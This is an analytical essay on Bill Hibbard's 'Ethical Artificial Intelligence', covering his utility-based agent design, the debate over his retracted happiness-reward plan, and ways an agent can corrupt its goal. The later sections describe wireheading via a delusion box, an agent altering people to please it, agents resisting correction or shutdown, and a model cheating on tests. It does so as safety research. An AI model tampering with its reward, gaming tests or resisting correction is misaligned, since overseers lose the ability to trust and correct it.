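# Bill Hibbard's "Ethical Artificial Intelligence" (2014–2015): Its Design for Safe AI and Its Politics

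## The first proposal: machines rewarded by human happiness

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, by Bill Hibbard (2014), is a free book about designing AI systems that would stay safe after becoming more intelligent than people. Hibbard defines such systems by equations before anyone can build them, looks for ways a machine following the equations would do harm, and then changes the equations. He posted the book on the preprint server arXiv in November 2014 and issued a first edition in November 2015. He is an emeritus senior scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, with degrees in mathematics and computer science, and the principal author of Vis5D and other open-source programs for visualizing data. The book combines new material with several peer-reviewed papers, including *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* and *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, both from 2012. In an interview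 with Muehlhauser (2015), *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard said he made the book free because the publisher of his 2002 book owns its copyright and charges more than $100 for a printed copy.

Hibbard's ideas about safe AI began with a short 2001 column in which he proposed building machines that find human happiness rewarding. He had abandoned the plan by 2012. His later notation makes it easier to see what was wrong with it.

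### An agent defined by equations

An agent is any system that repeatedly acts on its environment and receives observations from it. At each time step, the agent takes one action and receives one observation. The history, h, is the sequence of actions and observations so far. The agent's environment model, ρ, represents what it has learned about how the world works as probabilities. The term ρ(o | ha) is the probability of observing o if the agent takes action a after history h. In Hibbard's example of a self-driving car, a is driving down a certain street and o is seeing Bud's Diner on the right.

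A utility function, u, gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1. The agent knows an outcome only through its own history, so Hibbard treats outcomes and histories as the same thing.

Actions have uncertain results, so the agent has to compare their average scores. Hibbard imagines an AI police officer watching a hitman take aim at a victim. Each man may end up dead, wounded or unhurt, which makes nine possible outcomes. The designer scores them from 0 (both dead) to 1 (nobody shot), with the victim's fate counting for much more than the hitman's. The officer multiplies each score by its probability and adds the results, which gives 0.764 for shooting and 0.36 for holding fire, so it shoots. Holding fire has a better chance of the ideal outcome, but its average is lower because it also carries a 70% chance that the victim dies.

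Most choices play out over many steps. Hibbard handles this with a discount, γ, a number between 0 and 1: utility one step away counts γ times as much as utility now, utility two steps away γ² times as much, and so on. The whole agent then fits in three lines, numbered as in the book:

v(h) = u(h) + γ · maxₐ v(ha)   (2.3)

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)   (2.4)

π(h) = argmaxₐ v(ha)   (2.5)

The value of a history is its utility now plus the discounted value of the best action available next. The value of an action is the average value of the histories it could lead to, weighted by their probabilities. The agent's policy, π, is to take the action with the highest value. Equations 2.3 and 2.4 each use the other, so the calculation branches like a chess player's analysis of possible moves and every reply to them. Since no utility exceeds 1, the total can never exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when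 γ is 0.9, even if time has no last step.

Hibbard puts the agent's ethics into its utility function, u. He argues that this loses no generality, because a utility function can express any preferences that are complete (the agent can always rank two outcomes or call them equal) and transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C). It can even express a code of rules, if u scores a history by how many rules the agent broke and how badly.

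A reward is a special case of utility, a number that the agent receives from its environment along with the observation and is built to maximize. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Hibbard says that the rewards in reinforcement learning are part of the problem the agent has to solve, whereas the utility function of an ethical AI should be part of the designer's solution. The difference matters in practice because a powerful agent may be able to interfere with anything that comes from its environment, including its rewards.

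The computer scientist Marcus Hutter gets the model ρ from an ideal agent called AIXI, which considers every computer program that would have produced the observations so far and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Shorter programs therefore count for more, and one that is ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. Nobody can run AIXI, because Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever halt. This means the search cannot always distinguish a program that is about to print the right observations from one that will run forever.

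Hibbard keeps the idea of learning a model by searching for programs, but he replaces the rewards from the environment with a utility function. He allows only finite models, reasoning that the universe holds a finite amount of information. His agent also settles on the single most probable program given its history, whereas AIXI averages over infinitely many. With these changes the search can finish in principle, but it is infeasible in practice. With ten possible actions and ten possible observations at each step, looking ten steps ahead means evaluating 10²⁰ histories. The equations are meant for analysis, and Hibbard told Muehlhauser that any working version of the book's most developed agent would have to use approximations.

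### The 2001 column

Hibbard's *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a column in the magazine *Computer Graphics*, has no equations. It was prompted by a popular talk by Ray Kurzweil on intelligent machines, and its discussion of safety begins with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that forbid robots to harm people. Hibbard thought any such laws were hopeless because laws are ambiguous and need judgment to apply, and he worried that a superintelligent machine might look for loopholes in them.

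Hibbard argued that brains learn because some things reinforce behavior and others discourage it, as food and pain do for animals. He therefore proposed that human happiness should be what reinforces a machine's behavior, and he was willing to call this arrangement love.

In Hibbard's proposal, engineers first train "relatively simple machines" to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They then wire the trained recognizer permanently into a far more capable machine as its innate emotion, so that signs of happiness strengthen the behavior that led to them and signs of unhappiness weaken it. In the book's terms, the recognizer's output is a reward. The machine also learns to forecast happiness, much as investors' programs forecast the prices of securities, and these forecasts serve as reinforcement too, so that it doesn't pursue only immediate happiness.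 He would also use predicted measures of the quality of life, such as health and wealth.

Hibbard recognized that a machine that maximized average happiness might be reinforced for causing the deaths of unhappy people, so he modeled the machine on a mother who values each child and puts her energy where it is needed. A machine that valued our company might force itself on us, so he wanted it to value our desire for its company instead. He also thought it should have no values in its own interest, because nobody could follow its thoughts well enough to resolve a conflict between its interests and ours.

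Hibbard worried that a machine rewarded for average human happiness could raise its score by killing unhappy people, which changes the population that produces the score. He did not yet see that the machine could also change that population by altering people while keeping them alive.

The column summarized the draft of a book published in 2002 under the same title, *Super-Intelligent Machines*. The book kept the aim of promoting everyone's happiness and gave politics more prominence. In the chapter *Public Education and Control* (2002), Hibbard argues that machines will serve the happiness of all, rather than that of small groups or the machines themselves, only if the public understands the issues and takes control of the machines' design. He later told Muehlhauser that this had been the book's central point.

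A paper from the same year, *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*, proposed a theory of how simple reinforcement could produce wise behavior. A learner whose reward comes long after the act that earned it has trouble working out which act to credit. In this theory, consciousness is a simulator that solves the problem by replaying and rehearsing events at close intervals. A superintelligent machine would simulate human social life in detail, and so learn to handle conflicts between people and the ambiguities of happiness. Hibbard relied heavily on this theory to answer later criticism.

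### Tiny smiling faces

Most of it came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. (The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Hibbard's book lists as his second affiliation.) In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) in which he quoted the column as an example of technical failure. He suggested that a superintelligence with Hibbard's recognizer might fill the galaxy with molecule-sized pictures of smiling faces, because if the recognizer counted them as smiles, they would be a much easier source of reward than happy people.

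The argument behind the image is in Yudkowsky's blog post *Magical Categories* (2008). It starts from a story in which the US Army wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained one on 50 photos of tanks among trees and 50 photos of trees alone, and it sorted another 100 photos without a mistake. In the Pentagon's own tests, it did no better than chance. The tank photos had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. Yudkowsky could never trace an original source for the story and offers it as a parable.

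Labeled examples leave many possible concepts open. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images, and 2 to the power of *that* number of ways to divide them into smiles and everything else. Any realistic set of labeled photos fits a vast number of those divisions. If the training set separates smiles from frowns, cats and boats, one concept that fits it excludes molecular smileys and another includes them, and the photos give no reason to prefer either. The choice depends on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to generalize one way and not another. Yudkowsky says people reject the molecular face at once because they silently consult everything else they care about, which the labels do not contain.

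Such a machine would also seem fine for years, because while it is weak it can get smiles only by pleasing people. An essay in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) describes the same pattern, in which early success seems to confirm the method until the machine acquires the technology to no longer need us. Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) had already cited the column and his argument with its author.

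Hibbard responded indignantly in an email of 5 June 2006, writing that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer that was better than any human at reading faces and would "certainly not be fooled" by tiny pictures. His public *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) accuses Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine clever enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a person.

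The charge conflates two parts of Hibbard's design, the recognizer and the rest of the machine. In the column, engineers train the recognizer early and then fix it in place. The rest of the machine may know that a molecular smiley is not a happy human, but that knowledge doesn't affect its reward, which comes from the recognizer. Yudkowsky's answer of 6 June 2006 was close to this. He wrote that the AI *is* the code, and that nobody hands it the code to check against what the programmers meant. In an email of 12 June, he added that telling two things apart is easy, and that the difficulty is whether the machine will *classify* them as its designers would. Rob Bensinger answered the charge of contradiction differently in a comment under Yudkowsky's post, arguing that an early AI could be smart enough to design its more intelligent successors but still too dumb to understand human values.

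Yudkowsky's counting argument is weaker than its enormous numbers make it seem, though. A child learning the word "smile" faces the same number of possible concepts and ends up with the right one. Hibbard made roughly this point in his reply of 15 June 2006. He argued that people have learned to agree very widely about what counts as a human being, and that a machine could learn this too if agreement with people reinforced its classifications. Whether it would do so depends on the biases of a learner that did not exist in 2006, and neither man could show what those biases would be. A designer should still worry that the agent searches for whatever scores highest. A recognizer that is right about every ordinary face but wrong about one peculiar object remains dangerous if the agent can find that object and manufacture it.

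By then Hibbard had changed the design. In a 2004 paper he proposed two simultaneous learning processes, in which people's agreement would reinforce the machine's recognition of happiness and recognized happiness would reinforce its actions. This is an improvement because the recognizer keeps learning as the world changes. In the same email of 15 June he repudiated hard-wired recognition and wrote that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 paper. Yudkowsky, whose chapter mentions the revision in a footnote, saw no relevant difference. He argued that the machine would produce tiny molecular speakers that chirp approval instead of smileys.

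### Changing the people

Even if Hibbard was right about recognition and the machine never mistakes an imitation for a happy person, it might still make people happy by altering them.

Yudkowsky had raised both dangers in a single sentence in May 2003. He wrote that a machine rewarded for expressions of happiness could obtain its reward through "euphoride", an imaginary happiness drug, or through quintillions of tiny mannequins. Only the mannequins are a failure of recognition, because the people who take the drug are real and so are their smiles.

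In his reply of 30 May 2003, Hibbard treats the two as one mistake. He says an intelligent mind builds a model of the world that connects happiness with family, food, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. It acts on that model for the long term. He delights in the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but his model of the world never leads him to consider drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

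This argument has some force against the mannequins but very little against the drug. A model of the world predicts an action's results, and the reward determines how the machine values them. A machine that considered long-term results would avoid the drugs we know, because addiction makes people miserable, but it would accept a drug that left everyone permanently content. Hibbard cares about more than the sound of his wife's voice, so he does not drug her. The machine he proposed had no such further concern unless the recognizer happened to supply it.

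*Magical Categories* briefly distinguishes the two dangers. Near the end, Yudkowsky supposes that Hibbard's machine has a flawless concept of a human smile, and predicts that once it was powerful enough, it would wire your face into a permanent smile and start making copies. An anonymous commenter on the post thought the smileys were a foolish example and offered a better one, an AI that puts a drug in the water supply that really does make everybody profoundly content.

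Hibbard came close to this problem in the June 2006 exchange but did not see it as a problem. He imagined a superintelligence concluding that people would be happier in other physical forms, and he worried about whether the machine would still recognize them as human. He also listed the features that a fair test of his ideas should include. The machine would score the dead as maximally unhappy, so it would never gain by killing unhappy people. It would gain nothing simply from changing the number of people, and it would give unhappiness more weight than happiness. These are sensible precautions, but none of them stops the machine from changing living people to make them easier to satisfy. If anything, the extra weight on unhappiness gives it a reason to start with the most discontented people.

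In April 2012 Hibbard was still defending the machine's ability to learn. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), he argued that people become good at knowing what those close to them value, and that much more intelligent machines should be able to do the same. Five months later, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he retracted his proposal for a different reason. He wrote that an AI of the kind he had proposed would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. His 2004 and 2008 papers contained the same error, though by 2008 the machine's goal had become people's "long-term life satisfaction". Hibbard declared the smiley-face argument moot. It was moot for the 2001 plan, which he had withdrawn, but how a machine will extend a concept beyond its examples is still an open question for any design that learns human values from data, including the one in his book.

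Hibbard repeats the concession in Section 7.3 of the book. He quotes his 2001 sentence about faces, voices and body language and writes that the proposal might lead AI agents to alter humans "to increase their expressions of happiness". A drawing shows a machine that earns its reward by helping a man and then operates on his brain so that it gets the reward whether or not it helps him. Hibbard calls this corruption of the reward generator. He credits Hutter and the researcher Daniel Dewey with describing it, and does not mention Yudkowsky's drug or the permanent smile. He proposes to fix the problem by scoring the future by the judgment of people as they were before the agent began to act on them.

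## A utility function built from everyone's values

An agent that scores the future by people's judgment has to know what people value. Hibbard doubts that anyone could write those values down as rules. He wants the agent to learn each person's values as numbers and then combine them into a single utility function.

### Numbers instead of rules

Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. An AI police officer facing a hitman will probably break this law whatever it does. Hibbard finds the same problem in ordinary instructions. He imagines a company, Omniscience, whose AI converses with everyone, and a chief executive who tells it to maximize profits without harming anyone. The AI asks whether a hard bargain counts as harm, and adds that being generous with everyone would make the company fail and so harm the stockholders. The executive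 can't settle such cases one by one, because doing so would require understanding the AI's model of society, which is too complex for a human mind.

Assigning a number to how much each outcome matters settles these conflicts. In the hitman example, the victim's fate adds 0 to the score if he is dead, 0.4 if wounded and 0.8 if unhurt, while the hitman's adds 0, 0.1 or 0.2. Shooting scores 0.764, of which 0.724 comes from the victim's 89% chance of escaping unhurt and 3% chance of a wound, and 0.04 from the hitman's 10% chance of escaping unhurt and 20% chance of a wound. Holding fire scores 0.36, of which 0.2 comes from the hitman, who is certain to stay unhurt, and 0.16 from the victim.

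The answer depends on the scores as much as on the probabilities. If the designer counts the two lives equally, each man adds 0, 0.25 or 0.5 to the score. Shooting now then scores about 0.55 and holding fire scores 0.6, so the officer lets the hitman fire.

Both sets of scores are complete and transitive, and Hibbard requires nothing more of preferences for a utility function to express them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a related theorem in 1944 about preferences among gambles. Their theorem also assumes continuity (some mixture of a better and a worse gamble is exactly as good as one in between) and independence (mixing the same third gamble into two others doesn't change which is better). Hibbard argues that his agent doesn't need these as separate assumptions, because it derives its preferences among gambles from its scores for outcomes.

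That is correct, but a ranking of outcomes does not determine the scores. Suppose the nine outcomes of the hitman example stay in their original order, but the best one scores 1 and the other eight are spaced evenly from 0 to 0.07. The officer now holds fire, by an expected score of 0.124 to 0.068, because holding fire offers a 10% chance that nobody gets shot and shooting offers only 1%. So the designer has to decide how much better one outcome is than another, and the theorem does not help with that.

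Hibbard presents all this as a case for utilitarian ethics, and he answers the usual objections. He responds to the charge that utilitarians ignore intentions by saying that people infer intentions from behavior, which a history records, and that a machine's creators are responsible for its utility function in any case. Another objection is that utilitarians put a price on life. He replies that a function can score whole histories by the life and health in them, without counting money. This works only if the function ignores wealth altogether, because a function that lets extra wealth make up for an extra death does put a price on life. His best reply is to the objection that some things, such as two people's pain, can't be compared. He says society already makes such comparisons when it decides how much to spend on schools and hospitals, and that if designers leave them out, some nonhuman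 process will make them.

### Actions, not drives

In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would have "basic drives", such as protecting themselves, preserving their utility functions and acquiring resources. For example, a machine designed only to win at chess might dismantle the world for material to build a more powerful chess computer.

Hibbard had seen a harmless version of this. In 1980 he wrote a program that played the board game Othello and learned how much weight to give each feature of a position. It improved greatly when he added a feature that counted the program's available moves minus its opponent's. After that nobody in his department could beat it, and its opponents often had only one or two legal moves left, because limiting their choices helped the program win.

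Hibbard accepts Omohundro's examples but rejects the word "drives". In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), he points out that his agent has only a utility function, a model of the environment and actions chosen to maximize utility. It has no other motive that might conflict with maximizing utility. He therefore calls self-protection and resource-seeking unintended instrumental actions. The agent will spy, lie or seize resources only if doing so raises its expected utility.

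In keeping with the new name, Hibbard would put the effort into the utility function, whereas a designer who thinks in terms of drives might try to block each one. Hibbard thinks there are too many harmful actions to list, and people would welcome some instrumental actions, such as scientific discovery. If the utility function falls whenever people's health and well-being fall, the agent has no reason to take what those people need. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, give another reason to work on the goal itself: a powerful machine would treat any rule outside its goals as an obstacle, and might delete the rule from its code or build a new machine without it.

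Omohundro's warning still applies under the new name, though. Hibbard shows that the danger disappears when the utility function is right, but far more functions are wrong, and Omohundro's argument covers those. An agent with even a slightly wrong function would still protect itself against people who tried to correct it.

### One agent to watch and another to act

The design depends on learning human values accurately, but people are bad at describing their own. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which researchers showed men photographs of two women and asked which was more attractive. The researchers then handed each man a photograph and asked him to explain his choice, but sometimes they had secretly swapped it for the one he had rejected. Very few men noticed the swap. The others explained a choice they hadn't made, and some cited the woman's smile when the woman they had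 actually picked looked solemn.

Hibbard concludes that a machine should learn values statistically, as translation programs learn languages. Programs that learn from large samples of real text translate better than programs that follow rules written by linguists. But nobody can check a rating of a future that no one has lived in, as a bilingual reader can check a translation. Muehlhauser and Helm distrust learning from examples for a similar reason. A superintelligent machine would create situations unlike any in its training. They would rather work out what people would want if people knew more and had the desires they wished to have.

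Learning values also raises a circular problem. Only a powerful AI could learn everyone's values accurately, but a powerful AI is unsafe until it has learned them. The 2012 paper's solution is to split the work between two agents.

The first agent only observes. It watches people, their surroundings and their conversations for a period that its designers choose, then reports the most probable model of the world, including a model of each person. It also needs to learn how people respond to an AI's actions, so a large number of separate surrogate agents act in its place. Each surrogate is an AI of about human level that talks with only one person and with no other surrogate. Hibbard reasons that a surrogate that knows only one person will never acquire the model of human society that would make it dangerous.

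Hibbard proves that the first agent will report its model accurately and do nothing else. The agent picks the program q that maximizes the product of q's prior probability, which is higher for shorter programs, and the probability that q would produce the recorded history. The agent can't gain anything by lying, because its report can't change the recorded history and the agent doesn't predict what people will do with the report.

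The proof is sound for the agent the equation describes, but it doesn't cover the surrogates. They act in the world, and the paper simply calls them safe. A designer who can already build a safe human-level agent for every person on Earth has solved much of the problem the design is supposed to solve.

The second agent acts, using values from the first agent's model. For each future it might bring about, it has a model of each person, as that person is today, explore an interactive simulation of the future and rate it from 0 to 1. The model may give different ratings with different probabilities, so the agent takes their average, weighted by probability. Models of parents or guardians answer for young children. Hibbard thinks this is better than asking people to describe their values, because a modeled person can judge an enormous number of futures that the real person would never think of.

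### Combining the ratings

The agent then needs one number for each future. Suppose three people rate future X at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and all rate future Y at 0.6. X has the higher average because two people's gains outweigh the third person's misery.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls offered an alternative to averaging. He argued that people should choose society's rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would hold, and that economic inequalities should bring the greatest benefit to the least well-off. Hibbard turns this into the maximin rule, which scores each future by its lowest rating and so favors Y.

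Hibbard rejects maximin too. Even the most progressive societies help people other than the worst-off, and a single inconsolable person would keep the minimum low whatever the agent did. Death causes a worse problem. If the dead count as 0, no action can raise the minimum above 0. If the agent drops them from the calculation, it can raise the minimum by killing the least satisfied person.

His compromise is to average the ratings only after passing each one through a concave function f, which always rises but more and more slowly. He compares this to progressive taxation but does not specify a formula. One that fits his conditions is f(x) = (3x − x²)/2. It is three times as steep at 0 as at 1, so a small gain for someone at the bottom counts three times as much as the same gain for someone at the top. A milder curve, f(x) = 1.1x − 0.1x², also fits his conditions.

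| Rule | X (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) | Y (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.633 | 0.600 | X |
| Maximin | 0.100 | 0.600 | Y |
| f(x) = (3x − x²)/2 | 0.678 | 0.720 | Y |
| f(x) = 1.1x − 0.1x² | 0.642 | 0.624 | X |

The first curve gives the same result as maximin, and the second gives the same result as the average. The choice of f therefore determines how much the agent will sacrifice one person for others, and Hibbard does not specify f.

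Any such curve also has a theoretical drawback. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if a society's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern assumptions, and the society is indifferent whenever all its members are, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses this theorem to justify adding up utilities. The curve breaks the indifference condition. Suppose everyone is offered either a certain 0.45 or a coin flip that gives them all 0 or all 1. If the ratings reflect how people gamble, everyone prefers the coin flip, which averages 0.5. With the first curve, the agent scores the certain outcome at 0.574 and the coin flip at 0.5, so it chooses the certain outcome against everyone's preference.

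Hibbard could reply that the ratings do not measure people's attitudes to risk, since the modeled people rate futures and not gambles. But then the agent decides for them how much risk to take. This weakens the 2012 paper's main safety argument. Hibbard admits he can't prove the second agent avoids every unintended behavior, but he argues that it will not cause human extinction, because every sane person would give extinction nearly the lowest rating. That rules out an action that is sure to kill everyone, but not one that only risks doing so. Suppose everyone rates the present at 0.6, the success of some project at 0.7 and extinction at 0, and each outcome would last equally long. An agent that averages the ratings will go ahead if the risk of extinction is below about 14%. With the first curve, it will still accept a risk of 10%.

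Developers who train language models on human feedback also have to combine many people's preferences. They usually ask people which of two responses is better, pool the answers and train a reward model on them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that under idealized conditions this amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that here ranks responses by how often people prefer them to a randomly chosen alternative.

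One comparison per person does not show how strongly anyone feels. In the three-person example, it would show only that two people prefer X, and the result would be the same if the third person barely minded. Hibbard's ratings do record strength of feeling. Halpern and colleagues also discuss Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities together. It closely resembles Hibbard's compromise, because multiplying utilities ranks futures in the same way as adding their logarithms, and the logarithm is a concave curve. Nash welfare also ranks Y above X, by 0.216 to 0.081.

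### Whose ratings count, and for how much

Hibbard concedes that he has no rigorous basis for adding one person's ratings to another's. He argues that the alternative is worse, because an agent that could not combine people's values would have to serve one person, who would become a dictator. He likens limiting everyone's ratings to the range from 0 to 1 to "one person, one vote". He also expects averaging over many people to cancel out individual inconsistencies, although it won't cancel a bias that most of them share.

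The fixed range gives everyone the same maximum influence, so if two people both use the whole scale, someone who would die in one future has no more influence than someone who would be bored in it. The range also rewards exaggeration. If the two people who prefer X rate it 1 and Y 0, and the third does the reverse, X wins by 0.667 to 0.333. Concave curves that run from 0 to 1 don't change ratings of exactly 0 and 1, so the result is a majority vote and the curves no longer protect the third person. The agent questions models of people rather than the people themselves, but an accurate model of someone who would exaggerate will exaggerate too. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that voting separately on each decision, and counting only which option each person prefers, removes the incentive to exaggerate, but this also discards the strength of feeling that Hibbard's curve needs.

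Even if people rate honestly, a tyranny of the majority is possible. With the first curve, 41 people who rise from 0.60 to 0.62 outweigh one person who falls from 0.60 to 0. A steeper curve would require more people, but as long as it keeps rising smoothly, small gains for enough people can justify ruining someone. Hibbard answers that the public as a whole is probably more trustworthy than a set of rules and the few judges who interpret them. He acknowledges that the Nazis came to power in a democracy and that slavery persisted for decades under the US constitution.

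A limit on harm would give firmer protection. Wojtowicz and colleagues derive methods that maximize total welfare while ensuring that no person or group falls below a set minimum. Maximin is the special case that protects the worst-off person as much as possible. In the three-person example, a minimum of 0.3 would exclude X no matter how many people liked it. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the outcome, and someone still has to choose the minimum.

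The design also requires an AI to know everyone intimately. Hibbard calls it "very intrusive" and sees no way to give an agent human values without intrusion. He points out that people already reveal their characters in web searches and their movements through their phones, and he proposes a contract in which people consent to being modeled and in return their values count. He considers two ways to opt out. Someone could refuse to talk to a surrogate, but the first agent would still observe and model that person, perhaps less accurately. Someone could also refuse modeling altogether, but would then have no direct influence on the agent and would be protected only by other people's compassion. Consent is therefore not entirely free, because people who want privacy from a very powerful machine must give up their say in what it does.

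The sum also needs a list of people. The designers write the first one, which includes only people alive when the second agent starts, so the agent can't raise its score by creating people who are easy to please. People on the list later decide by consensus whom to add, which could include beings that humans or machines have created in new ways. The dead stay on the list with a rating of 0, much as Hibbard had proposed in 2006. This design leaves the hard moral question of who counts to the people already on the list, who may have reasons to keep others off it. Anyone they leave out affects the sum only to the extent that people on the list care about them.

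### The comparison with Russell

The 2012 paper won the Singularity Institute's prize for the best safety paper at that year's conference on artificial general intelligence. Hibbard says people then largely forgot it. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019), he compares it with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's new book, *Human Compatible*, and takes the resemblance as "a form of vindication".

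Russell proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what they are, and that human behavior should be its ultimate source of information about them. Hibbard finds all three principles in his own design. Both men would have the machine learn a separate model of each person's preferences. Russell suggests showing people films of possible future lives, which is similar to Hibbard's idea of having modeled people explore simulations. Hibbard regrets not citing research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behavior. He also calls his concave curve "a hack", though he knows of no good theoretical answer to the problem it addresses.

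Hibbard's design matches Russell's least closely in how it handles uncertainty. Hibbard's first agent begins with no knowledge of human preferences, but the second acts as if the single most probable model of the world and everyone in it were true, though it can replace that model as it learns more. Russell wants the machine to stay uncertain while it acts, because a machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to ask them and to let them switch it off. Hibbard's second agent consults its models of people instead. If the modeled people give higher ratings to futures in which the agent keeps running, it has a reason to resist the real people who try to stop it.

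## Three ways an agent can corrupt its own goal

Even an agent with a carefully built utility function may raise its score in ways its designers never wanted. It can fake its own observations or alter the people whose ratings make up the score. It can also hold on to a goal that its designers meant to update. Hibbard's fixes for the first two problems make the third worse, because both tie the goal to things that go out of date.

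### Faking the observations

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put wires into rats' brains and gave the rats levers that sent a current through the wires. Rats with a wire in a reward center went to great lengths to press the lever, and in later experiments rats chose the current over food until they starved. AI researchers call the equivalent behavior in machines wireheading.

In 2011 Ring and Orseau gave the problem a mathematical form in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They imagined a delusion box, a device that sits between the agent and the world and can change anything the agent observes. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary act on the world and a program for the box to run. The box passes every observation through unchanged until the agent programs it to do otherwise.

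A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Whether it does so depends on P, the probability it gives to the box's existence, and on r̄, the average reward it expects from honest work. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes that honest work earns full reward in any world without a box. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when

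P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If honest work earns an average reward of 0.5, the agent must be more than 67% sure that the box exists before it switches. That threshold rises to 91% if honest work earns 0.9. Exploring can make the agent as sure as it needs to be, so a higher reward for honest work only delays the switch.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent would use the box. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations would fake them, and an agent that scores points for correct predictions would feed itself a predictable sequence. Only a knowledge-seeking agent would avoid using the box constantly, because it can learn little from a program it wrote itself. Hibbard doesn't adopt this solution. Such an agent could still seize resources for its research, and he wants a repair that works for goals people choose.

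A deluded agent can still do harm. Ring and Orseau also considered an agent whose code the environment can overwrite. They argue that, in a simplified case, the best possible reward-maximizer with a delusion box acts exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. It receives full reward as long as its code stays intact, so all it has left to do is protect itself.

Hibbard's fix, from *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), is to compute utility from the agent's learned model of the world rather than directly from its observations. He gives the example of his dogs, which he can't see. He believes they are in the kitchen and, since he can't hear them, that they are resting and reasonably happy. He bases this on a mental model built from observations. A film wouldn't change his view of the dogs, because he knows films are make-believe.

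An agent's model, q, likewise has internal states that stand for things the agent may not see. Usually several histories of those states, each written z, could explain what the agent has observed. The agent scores each one and averages the scores by probability:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)   (6.9)

One of Hibbard's examples amounts to predicting a switch. Every fourth step, the world flips a coin to decide whether the switch is on or off, and the setting then stays the same until the next flip. The agent scores 1 when it correctly predicts the next setting and 0 when it doesn't. It can see the switch unless it uses its delusion box, which shows it whatever it likes. An agent that keeps watching is right on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so it averages (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. An agent that leaves the box on is always guessing and averages 0.5. (Read strictly,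 Hibbard's equations make the agent predict before it sees the current setting, which lowers 0.875 to 0.75 but doesn't affect the argument.)

Hibbard's example does not quite support his conclusion that the agent will not delude itself. The agent needs to look only once every four steps, just after the coin flip, and could use the box the rest of the time without losing anything. In a fully predictable world, an agent that had learned the rules would have no reason to look at all. Hibbard acknowledges this limit and replies that our universe is fundamentally random, so an agent always gains something by watching. A stronger defense of his repair is that the agent's model predicts that the box will change what the agent sees but not the switch, so using the box can never raise the score, even in a predictable world.

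It is harder to connect the designers' words to a model that the agent built for itself. In the example, the utility function refers to "the environment variable that is observed", and the agent has to find a variable that matches this description. The function fails if no variable matches or if several do. Hibbard also imagines a function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy, which requires the agent to recognize John Smith and his health. He expects designers to manage this but gives no general method. His design for human values avoids part of the problem by questioning modeled people in ordinary language, so nobody has to find their values inside the program. The design still depends on an accurate model. In Hibbard's example of an inaccurate one, an agent mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself in the head.

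Later researchers studied a wider class of such problems under the name "reward tampering". Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, kept the reward but had the agent treat it as evidence of what a person values. The person observes the true state of the world and gives a reward, and a "self-delusion function" describes what happens to that reward before it reaches the agent. If the agent has fixed its sensor at 1, for example, the function turns every reward into 1. A constraint on the agent's actions removes the incentive to fake the evidence.

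Current models also score well without doing a task as intended, which developers call reward hacking. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that GLM-5.3 violated instructions in tests by the security company Irregular. Of the failures Hibbard describes, this most resembles self-delusion, because the result looks good but the model didn't do the work as asked. However, GLM-5.3 broke instructions to reach a correct answer, whereas Ring and Orseau's agent changes its own input. A model-based utility function would not stop this kind of cheating if it assigned full utility to a correct answer regardless of how the agent got it.

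### Altering the people who judge

An agent that sees the world accurately can still corrupt its goal by changing the people in it. Hibbard retracted his 2001 plan because of this problem, and his later design has the same problem if the agent asks the people living in each possible future to rate that future.

Suppose the agent can either cure a disease or rewire everyone's brain to be content with anything. People would rate their lives at 0.8 after the cure and 1.0 after the rewiring, so the agent chooses the rewiring. Now suppose the people alive today explore both futures and rate the cure at 0.8 and the rewiring at 0.1. If only their ratings count, the agent chooses the cure.

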